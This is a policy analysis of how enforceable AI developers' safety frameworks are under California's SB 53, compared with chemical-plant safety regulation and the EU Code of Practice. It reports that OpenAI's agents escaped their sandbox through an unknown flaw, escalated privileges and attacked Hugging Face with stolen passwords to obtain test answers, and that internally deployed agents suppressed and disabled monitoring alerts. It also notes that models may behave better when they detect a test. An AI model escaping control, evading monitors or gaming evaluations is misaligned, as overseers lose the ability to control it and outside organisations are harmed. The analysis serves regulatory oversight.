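OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It based this reading on the neighbouring column, which describes the risk and warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get round sandboxes and monitoring might undermine the company's control over every other risk. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous"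 and promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions.

Both readings have some support in the text. OpenAI can point out that each safeguard in the table answers the risk beside it, and the only misalignment risk in that row is tied to long-range autonomy. The critics can point to the conditions in the safeguards column itself. One item applies to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment, so the drafters evidently could have added a limit about autonomy and did not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The critics' reading is more natural, because a company checking what it must do will read the column of requirements. But the heading "guidelines" supports OpenAI's reading, and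 a judge could reasonably side with either party.

If the critics were right about the wording, OpenAI would have had few arguments left. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. It could still have argued that its internal use was not "large-scale", a term the framework does not define.

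If OpenAI was right about the wording, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody could reliably determine. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The system card includes some evidence that supports the Midas Project's view. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.

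OpenAI also treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied the High cybersecurity rating without definitive proof that the model had that capability, because it could not rule the capability out. It also lacked definitive proof about long-range autonomy, but took this as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The framework did not specify which way to decide when a test was missing, so OpenAI could do both.

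It is unclear how a court would interpret ambiguous wording. American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the critics. But when the government seeks a penalty, courts generally want the defendant to have had fair warning of what the law forbade, and OpenAI could argue that an unclear sentence gave none. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies when the defendant wrote the sentence. A chemical plant can seldom argue that it lacked fair warning of its own limits, because they are numbers.

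The critics' version of the clause is easy to draft:

> The head of preparedness must sign a safeguards report on misalignment before more than 50 employees use a model that the company treats as High for cybersecurity, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy.

An official could check the commitment using the list of user accounts and the date on the report. It would prevent OpenAI from letting its own engineers use a new coding model while the company is still working out whether the model is dangerous. It would also apply to models that could not carry out a long attack, and a company could avoid it for a while by limiting access to 49 users.

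OpenAI's version needs a test of autonomy, and a rule for when there isn't one:

> The company may omit the report if an outside tester has found, within the previous 60 days, that the model fails at least half of a fixed set of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. If nobody has run the test, the company must write the report.

This exception would let OpenAI use less capable models freely, but its experts would lose their discretion. A dangerous model might fail the tasks for a trivial reason, such as a badly configured tool, so the company would need another clause to cover that case. It would also have to pay for a test that goes out of date as models improve. In return, the last sentence removes the advantage of not having a test.

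The disagreement over wording mattered less by July, when OpenAI's models had reportedly worked without direction for days while attacking Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The company could still argue that a test is not a "deployment", a word the clause also depends on.

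### The Critical threshold and "all severity levels"

The July attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the highest rating in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that rating until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests. The exploit test requires the model to build, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many" well-defended critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not know about. The strategy test requires "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a general goal.

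Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models over the threshold, because they had worked alone over a weekend, tried several ways into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits. Calvin agreed that it looked that way. But Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston also identified the phrase that could defeat this argument, "all severity levels". It could mean that flaws of any grade count, but it more naturally means that a model must be able to exploit flaws of every grade, including those that give deep control of an operating system. On that reading, the July attack may not be enough evidence. The word "many" causes a similar problem, since a single attack reaches only a few systems.

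The critics have a better argument under the strategy test, which does not mention severity or "many" systems. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face to get the test answers, without being told to. The framework does not define "novel" or "hardened", so OpenAI could answer that the strategy was not novel because stolen passwords and an unknown flaw are familiar tools, or that a commercial website is not a hardened target.

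OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models met the standard. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, as High. It did not explain why the attack fell short of Critical or separately mention the other model, which was unreleased.

OpenAI has since shown what evidence it accepts for a Critical rating, which it first gave on 1 September to a different model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI based the rating on these attacks and on benchmark scores. An outsider can now argue that "many" systems need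 not be a large number, but only because OpenAI published the details of a case it decided against itself.

The promise to halt was just as hard to test. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In February, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same kind of doubt. If doubt was also enough to treat Astra as Critical, the duty to halt applied from 7 August. OpenAI paused a good deal of work that month, including its largest planned training run, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

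Whether that broke the promise depends on the word "specified". OpenAI had to stop only until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, and it listed stricter controls in the same announcement that raised the possibility. If those controls count as specified safeguards, the duty to stop ended almost as soon as it began. A stricter reading would require the safeguards to be in the framework itself. OpenAI wrote there that it "expect[s]" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical, but on 18 August, when Astra was suspected of reaching that level, the update was still only planned. Because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a commitment, it did not break a promise by missing it.

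A finding that the July models were Critical might not have helped the attorney general under SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats both tests almost word for word as its highest cybersecurity tier, but it contains no promise to halt development. The attorney general would have had to show that OpenAI's mitigations were not "appropriate", or that the older plan is also part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding. The newer plan gives the second argument some support, because it states that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices.

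A testable version could use an event as one trigger and a fixed test as the other:

> A model is Critical if it takes control of a system outside its test environment, through a flaw unknown to the system's maker, without a person choosing the target or the method. It is also Critical if outside testers find that it can take full control of three of the ten products on a published list. Within 24 hours of either event, the head of security must stop all training of the model and log when each run stopped. A run may restart only after the board's safety committee has recorded that the run meets the controls in the annex. If the facts are still in doubt after 24 hours, the stop applies.

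The clause would have serious drawbacks. A model could trigger a full stop by exploiting a trivial flaw in a neglected website. The stop would also halt training meant to make the model safer, which OpenAI prioritized when it moved work to more secure systems in August. The company would want an exception, and every exception would give it room to argue. The list of products would also become outdated. A fixed number can be too lenient as well. Astra, for example, would have fallen one product short on the browser and operating system evidence alone. The clause would therefore need a looser provision that lets the committee declare a model Critical on other evidence, much as "as soon as possible" supplements the written schedule in (e)(5).

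OpenAI has already written a rule of roughly this kind. In the monitoring system it described in August, software detects when a model crosses a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies the people, the trigger, the action and the deadline, and it calls for a pause when the teams are in doubt. An official with the paging records and the run logs could check every alarm. But the teams are only "expected" to pause, and OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post. To make it binding under SB 53, the company would have to put it in its framework. Keeping a precise commitment can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors.

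### Triggers based on forecasts

A threshold based on what a model has already done may come too late. Under the Preparedness Framework, one sign that a model is Critical for AI self-improvement is that it has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and can sustain that pace for several months. Dates of model releases and training runs would provide much of the proof. But at four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to be sure would have built about three new generations before the safeguards applied.

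Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a trigger that can apply earlier. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company can meet through observed or expected acceleration. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for the sale of its shares that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

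A duty triggered by a forecast lets a company prepare before the danger arrives, but it is difficult to enforce against a company that would rather not make the forecast. To prove a breach, an official would have to show what the company expected, and when. Engineers disagree, and an optimistic manager can choose the forecast that postpones the duty. Anthropic's disclosure does not test this problem, because the company declared the threshold met. A test case would arise only if a company denied expecting something its own staff had predicted.

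The schedule in (e)(5) suggests a way around this, since it requires the employer to write down a date and then meet it. A plan could require the head of research to record every three months the probability that AI will at least double the company's rate of progress within the next six. The extra safeguards would apply if the estimate reached 25%. An official could prove that nobody had recorded an estimate, or that the company had ignored one of 25% or more, even though it would be hard to prove that an estimate of 20% was wrong. The official could also compare the estimate with the company's forecasts for other purposes, such as budgets, orders for computer chips and statements to investors. A company that told investors to expect a sharp acceleration, and told its safety committee the opposite in the same quarter, would have to explain the difference.

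Staff have a reason to keep a forecast low if they know that a high one will trigger expensive safeguards and that the attorney general may read it. A plan can reduce this temptation by collecting estimates from several people separately and using the median, so that no single manager controls the result. The company would still benefit from a low forecast, so a forecast works better alongside an observed trigger than in place of one.

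## Setting a minimum the plan must meet

A developer that writes testable commitments makes itself easier to sue. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework but not for leaving one out, as long as the framework describes its approach to ten required subjects. Legislators can reduce the advantage of committing to less by holding every plan to a minimum that the company did not write. They could take the minimum from published technical standards, have a regulator judge each plan, or write the minimum into law.

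### The advantage of a vague plan

Suppose two developers each release six models in a year. One has promised that an outside laboratory will run four named tests on every model before release, so an official can check for 24 tests. The laboratory runs only 22 because it is short of staff. If each missing test counts as a violation, the developer faces penalties of up to $2 million. The other developer promised only "appropriate testing" and runs six tests, one per model. To show that it broke its promise, the attorney general would need experts to argue that six tests were too few.

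SB 53's ten required subjects do little to prevent this. A framework must describe how the developer uses outside standards, sets thresholds, applies mitigations, reviews them before release, brings in third parties, updates the framework, secures model weights, responds to incidents, governs these processes and handles risks from internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a late draft, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company could probably cover the subject of third parties by writing that it consults outside testers when it sees fit.

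The vetoed SB 1047 would have set a minimum. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a company could not have avoided the ban by promising less in its plan. It would also have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Officials would still have needed experts to prove that a risk was unreasonable. SB 53's author dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) credits SB 53 with "baseline requirements", but these are mostly duties to publish and report, and none sets a minimum level of safety.

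It is hard to tell how much the incentive affects what companies write. A $2 million penalty means little to a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary phrases in most of the frameworks they graded in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so companies already had other reasons to be vague, including uncertainty about how to test their models. In 2026, OpenAI had two plans and designated the one with no promise to halt development as its SB 53 framework. That choice fits the incentive better than the 2025 findings do, but it does not prove OpenAI's motive.

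Ziosi and co-authors list how detailed a plan must be among the choices California faces early in implementing the act. Unless the legislature lets an agency write binding rules on content, the state would have to settle this through guidance and lawsuits.

### Recognised engineering practice

PSM requires equipment to meet recognised engineering practice, and inspectors cited this requirement more than any other in OSHA's two emphasis programmes. Companies gain less from being vague under this requirement because outsiders wrote the engineering codes. A plant that sets no limit of its own for a pressure vessel must still keep to the limits in those codes.

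Employers may also write internal standards, for example where no published code fits an unusual piece of equipment. Many companies set internal standards stricter than the published code, which raises the same problem as SB 53. If OSHA could cite a plant for missing its own stricter target, the plant could reduce its risk of citation by setting a laxer one.

OSHA dealt with this in a 2016 enforcement memorandum, which replaced a 2015 version that industry associations had challenged in court. Broadly, a plant that falls short of its own stricter standard but meets the published one has not broken the duty to follow recognised practice. For example, if a code calls for measuring a pipe's thickness every five years and the plant's engineers have chosen every three, measuring after four would miss the plant's target but meet the code.

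The protection is incomplete because other PSM paragraphs still require the plant to follow its own documents. If the three-year interval appears in a maintenance procedure, OSHA could still try to cite the plant for ignoring it.

SB 53 has no published standard to use in place of a company's own plan. A developer that promises five tests and runs four has broken its framework, even if most experts would have accepted three. The legislature could copy OSHA's approach and excuse departures from unusually strict promises, but companies could then advertise strict safeguards and abandon them with little legal consequence. A smaller penalty for such departures would preserve some of the deterrent.

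How firmly a published standard binds a company also depends on its wording. The BP-Husky case, which arose from a 2009 inspection of the refinery in Oregon, Ohio, included a dispute over relief valves. If the inlet pipe is long or narrow, the pressure at a relief valve can drop as soon as the valve opens, so that it slams shut, opens again and may damage itself. An American Petroleum Institute (API) practice recommended that the pressure lost in the inlet pipe should not exceed 3% of the pressure at which the valve opens. For a valve set to open at 200 pounds per square inch, the limit is 6 pounds per square inch.

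OSHA charged the refinery over valves that exceeded the figure, but the Review Commission ruled for the company in 2018. OSHA had treated 3% as a limit, although the API had written it as a recommendation, and failed to prove that the valves fell outside recognised practice. The agency had explained in its 2016 memorandum that "shall" in a published code marks a mandatory minimum, while "should" marks a preferred method and leaves room for others. An AI law that required developers to follow "industry best practices" would lead to the same dispute over every "should" in those practices.

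AI also has few standards of this kind to borrow. The best-known documents, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, mostly describe how an organisation should assess risks, assign responsibility and review the results. They do not specify how often a test environment may leak or which score on which test makes a model too dangerous to release. If a law required developers to follow them, an enforcer would still have to rely on the company's own plan for those limits.

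Engineers agreed on codes for pressure vessels only after decades of vessels bursting, and the codes drew on those failures. AI developers have a much shorter record, and a new model can make last year's test useless. The developers also have most of the expertise, so they would probably write much of any standard. API, a trade association, had set no minimum requirements in its practice on hydrogen damage when Tesoro's heat exchanger ruptured.

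### Safety reports judged by a regulator

In Britain, the operator must show that its plan is good enough. The COMAH regulations on major accident hazards require every operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to show the authorities that it has done so. For most chemical sites, those authorities are the Health and Safety Executive and an environmental regulator.

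The safety report that operators of the most hazardous sites send to regulators must identify the ways a major accident could happen and show that the operator's measures are adequate. The operator must review it at least every five years. Regulators tell the operator their conclusions about the report. They must prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient, and they may prohibit it if the operator has not sent the report. They also charge the operator for the time they spend on this work.

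This reverses the incentive that SB 53 creates. In California, the attorney general will find it harder to prove a violation if a company's framework is vague. An operator that submits a vague report under COMAH has not made the demonstration it owes. Tesoro's hazard analyses listed safeguards without showing that they worked. A competent examiner could have rejected a report on that ground without first proving that the exchanger would fail.

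COMAH falls short of licensing because regulators do not formally approve the report. Britain adopted stricter rules for offshore oil and gas in response to the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. An offshore operator must submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough, and may not operate until the regulator accepts it.

After the Chevron refinery fire in Richmond, Chemical Safety Board investigators argued that California should adopt a safety case regime. Under PSM, they said, a refinery could complete every required activity without reducing its risks to a particular level. Chevron had studied its hazards but did not have to show a regulator that carbon steel was still acceptable for the pipe that burst. A safety case regime would have required this, and the regulator could have insisted on better metal before the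 pipe failed.

The Board's members disagreed, and in January 2014 two of the three voted to send the draft report for further study. California eventually kept its PSM system for refineries and strengthened it with rules that took effect in October 2017. The rules required more kinds of analysis, including formal reviews of the ways equipment can corrode or crack, but did not require refineries to obtain approval.

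Critics say safety cases turn into paper exercises. Their main example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards marked "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe, and treated the safety case as a way to document that.

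Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more broadly that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod case shows what happens without a capable outside examiner. The Ministry of Defence commissioned the safety case for its own aircraft, and no independent regulator could ground the fleet if the case was poor. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer rather than abolishing them. The reply is persuasive about the Nimrod but does not answer Leveson's objection, because an outside examiner also starts from the operator's argument. Examination has not prevented every accident either. The Buncefield oil depot north of London was in COMAH's top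 tier when a storage tank overflowed and caused an explosion in December 2005. The tank's level gauge had stuck and its backup switch did not work.

A regulator that judged AI safety reports would need specialists who can tell good safety arguments from bad ones, and an accepted method for making those arguments. Research on safety cases for AI was only beginning in early 2025, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Much of the evidence in a report would come from tests that a model might recognise as tests. Staffing is also a problem. The European Union's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

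### California's proposed baselines

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for a law that would go well beyond SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

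The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reposted CalMatters article, the state standards would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. They would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

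These are proposals, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown authority. His statement, as quoted by Lost Coast Outpost, does not mention baseline standards, which would do the most to remove the advantage of writing a vague plan.

California's shutdown power would do less to improve vague plans than Britain's prohibition power. British regulators can close a site with seriously deficient safety measures before anything goes wrong. California's power would apply in an emergency, when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. It would let officials stop a crisis but give developers little reason to write better plans beforehand. Officials would also need to learn of the emergency in time, and OpenAI itself learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later. A shutdown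 order could not recall a model whose weights other people had already copied.

Baseline standards need specific requirements, and referring to national and international standards leads back to the same general documents. The state could solve this by deciding how much risk is acceptable. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. The paper argues that regulators should set a similar limit for AI, and gives the example of a 10% chance per year that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

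A limit of this kind would restrict what a company could write. The paper describes how any two of the tolerated risk, the level of dangerous capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. As a simplified example, suppose the state tolerates a 1% annual chance of a particular attack, and tests suggest that a model without safeguards would create a 20% chance. The safeguards would then have to stop at least 95% of attempts that would otherwise succeed (20% × 0.05 = 1%). The developer could no longer call its safeguards "appropriate" if they stopped only half.

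The calculation depends on the 20%, and nobody can yet estimate that figure well. Aviation regulators can use long records of component failures. An AI developer would have to combine test results with expert guesses about how many attackers would try and how much the model would help them. Companies would dispute the estimates, and officials would again depend on competing experts.

The state could require some things before the science is settled. PSM requires specific actions, such as a documented response to every hazard analysis recommendation, even though it sets no general level of acceptable risk. A stronger law than SB 53 could require every framework to name a test for each threshold, identify the person who signs off on the result, and apply the stricter safeguards when no reliable test exists. A developer could not gain by leaving these out, because its framework would then break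 the law. The minimum would still be weak on substance, since a company could name a test that was too easy. BP met many requirements of this kind on paper at Texas City.

California's new auditor laws do not set a minimum for safety plans on their own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a 2026 bill whose minimum standards would have auditors check whether a system meets existing legal requirements. If SB 53 requires only a description, an auditor applying that minimum can check little more than whether the description exists and the company followed it.

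### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has gone further than California in specifying what a safety plan must contain. The table compares SB 53 with the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which applies to the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe how the developer defines and assesses them | Risk tiers must be measurable, refer to model capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached |
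| Acceptable risk | No requirement to define it | State and justify the criteria, and hold back a model that does not meet them |
| Future models | No forecast | Estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Outside testing | Describe the approach to using third parties | Use independent evaluators, with limited exceptions |
| Security | Describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights | Name the threats the measures must withstand, including insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state |
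| Who sees the plan | The public, with permitted redactions | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |

The Code would make some phrases in American frameworks harder to defend. A developer would have trouble calling a tier measurable if it defined the tier only as "severe" harm. The required forecast also gives officials a dated statement to compare with later events. But the company still chooses the numbers and decides what risk is acceptable. It could set a measurable tier so high that its models would never reach it, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the criteria were inadequate.

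Meta declined to sign the voluntary Code in 2025. Refusing to sign does not remove the minimum, because a provider that does not sign still has to show that it meets the AI Act's duties in some other way. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the Code's three chapters by other means. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, and included extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk.

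The Commission can now demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers are closer to COMAH than anything in SB 53, because officials can demand changes to a plan's substance without proving that the company broke its own promise.

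The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the incidents had raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider places on the European market, while the Code commits signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. If the Act covers only models placed on the market, the Commission could reject a framework as inadequate for a released model but have no clear authority over the experiments in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

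## Getting the records and checking them

Officials can enforce a safety plan, or a legal minimum, only if they can find out what the company did. OSHA's inspectors can walk into a refinery, ask for its records and inspect its equipment. California's attorney general has no such routine power over AI developers. He can issue a subpoena once he suspects wrongdoing, and he has accused OpenAI of responding to his subpoena with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

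### How OSHA inspected a refinery

OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007) gave inspectors a detailed method for checking refineries. OSHA observed that refineries usually had plenty of paperwork but followed it badly, so inspectors were to check whether employers kept the commitments in their own documents.

An inspection began with a meeting at which managers described the plant and the worst releases that could happen there. The team then asked for documents, often a list first and the files later. For example, it got a list of everyone who operated a unit, picked four hourly workers and one supervisor at random, and asked for their training records. This reduced the paperwork and kept the company from knowing beforehand which files the team would read.

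After walking around the plant, the team chose one or more units to examine closely. It considered the chemicals, the age of the equipment, past incidents and what the lead operators said. OSHA warned inspectors not to spend too long choosing, because one recent refinery disaster happened in a unit that people thought was among the safer ones.

The inspectors then worked through two sets of yes-or-no questions. OSHA published one set and kept the other secret. It planned to change the secret set every two to four weeks, and showed each version to inspectors about a week before they used it. A "no" normally led to a citation if OSHA could prove the other parts of its case. An AI regulator would have an even stronger reason for secrecy, because a developer that knew an official's exact test prompts could train its model to refuse them.

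The interviews covered things that documents could not show. Inspectors asked at least three operators whether they followed the procedures as written. They also asked at least three control-room operators whether they could shut down the unit in an emergency without permission, because supervisors might withhold that authority even if the procedure granted it. OSHA listed common reasons for ignoring a procedure to help inspectors frame their questions. One was a plant layout that made a step impossible, such as one that required an operator to climb a ladder to read an instrument while doing another job on the ground.

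Inspectors also compared records made for different purposes. If a unit was processing more oil than it was designed for, they looked for the change review that should have come first. They checked the incident reports against the hazard analysis and asked workers about near misses that appeared in neither. They looked up the chemical releases the refinery had reported to the EPA. They could use computer logs to check whether the flare, which burns off gas in an emergency, had been out of service.

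OSHA would not accept a tick alone on a hazard checklist. If a team answered "yes" to a question about whether equipment near roads was safely placed, the inspector expected a list of each piece of equipment, with the barrier or other protection that justified the answer.

### One relief valve

For relief valves, OSHA asked each refinery to list the test interval, the dates of the last two tests and the date of the next one. Suppose an inspector visits in March 2026 and finds this entry for a valve that should open at 200 pounds per square inch:

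| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Test interval in the plant's procedure | 3 years |
| Last two tests | May 2019 and June 2022 |
| Next test due | June 2025 |
| Result in June 2022 | Heavily fouled; opened at 232 pounds per square inch |

The valve's test is nine months overdue by the plant's own schedule, which supports one charge. The 2022 result supports another. Under the American Petroleum Institute's code for pressure vessels, the test interval "shall be reduced" when a valve was heavily fouled or stuck at its last test, but the plant kept it at three years. OSHA needs no expert for either charge. The 2022 test was also a month late, but OSHA's six-month deadline for citing that delay passed long ago.

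If the plant says it tested the valve in 2025, the inspector can check. A repair shop tests a relief valve by raising the pressure until the valve pops open, and it keeps its own report. The inspector can compare the serial number in that report with the one on the valve, look for the work order and talk to the mechanic who removed the valve. To fake the entry, the plant would need several people's accounts and records to match.

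The inspector should also look at the pipe on either side of the relief valve, because a closed valve there would make the relief valve useless. OSHA told inspectors to ask what kept such valves open and whether the refinery had audited that arrangement. At Geismar, Williams recorded valves on two exchangers as locked open but had locked only one. An inspector who looked at the equipment would have been able to answer both questions.

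The test record does not show whether the relief valve is large enough. OSHA had inspectors choose five valves and get their design calculations, but a dispute over the calculations would again involve competing engineers.

### The same check on an AI safeguard

An AI framework could contain a similar commitment. Suppose a company promises to test its filter on 400 requests for help with biological weapons before each release, and to release the model only if the filter blocks at least 95% of them. An official could ask for a list of the past year's releases, with the date of each release, the date of its test and the version of the filter tested, and then choose one release to check.

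Suppose the company released that model on 14 April. The filter had blocked 384 of the 400 requests (96%) on 10 April, which seems to meet the company's promise, but according to the engineering log, staff loosened it on 12 April because it was refusing harmless biology questions. The company therefore released a different filter from the one it tested. An official could prove this without knowing any biology by comparing the hashes of the two filters. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code.

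The official could also repeat the test, which is much easier with software than with a valve that someone has to remove from a pipe. A filter that blocks exactly 95% of such requests would miss 20 out of 400 on average, and would rarely miss more than 29. If the live filter missed 48, chance would be a very poor explanation, but 24 misses wouldn't show that it falls below the standard, because a filter that meets the standard would often miss that many.

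The official would learn more from new requests than from the company's old ones, though the company could argue that the new ones were harder. Unlike a valve, a model may behave better when it detects a test. The official can examine the April filter only if the company kept a copy.

### What California's attorney general can demand

SB 53 does not require developers to keep copies of their test logs, or of the models and filters they tested. Its only record-keeping rule applies to redactions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company that published an unredacted one-line summary of its tests would have no duty under the act to keep the underlying test results.

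The act does not require the company to hand over the unredacted version, so the attorney general would need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get it. The act also gives him no power to routinely visit a developer, interview its staff or test its models. He can use the general subpoena powers that California gives to the heads of state departments, but he first needs a reason to investigate.

OSHA can inspect a workplace without suspecting a violation, so its inspectors can discover a breach that nobody has reported. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that an employer can insist on a warrant, but OSHA can get one by showing that it chose the workplace under a neutral inspection plan. The European Commission also has more access than California, since it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model. New York will give this work to a dedicated office in its Department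 of Financial Services.

### Which incidents a developer must report

California's officials cannot check for themselves, so they depend on developers to report what goes wrong. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents.

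| Event | Counts only if | OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far less harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | The loss of control causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
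| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Under this narrow definition, the developer of the most capable model in the world would not have to report the theft of its weights unless someone was hurt.

OpenAI probably had no duty under California's AI law to report the attack by its escaped agents, mainly because nobody was hurt and the damage was too small. Press accounts have wrongly attributed the silence to a different part of the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But that exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI was testing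 how well its models could hack.

The state could still argue that the attack was a case of deception. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software packages for the sandbox, gained greater privileges and moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a flaw is not deception, and that the models used the stolen passwords against Hugging Face, not against their developer. The state would also have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

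A later disclosure fits the category better, because a company cannot easily describe ordinary internal use as a test designed to elicit deception. Boone reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI found in the autumn that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The 15-day deadline also depends on the developer noticing an escape, since the 15 days do not begin if its monitoring misses one. CyberScoop reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

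Under PSM's wider rule, chemical plants must investigate any event that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. A similar rule would make an AI developer investigate an escape even if it hurt nobody. The plant keeps the report, but an inspector can ask to see it. California's incident reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' identities removed.

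### The subpoena to OpenAI

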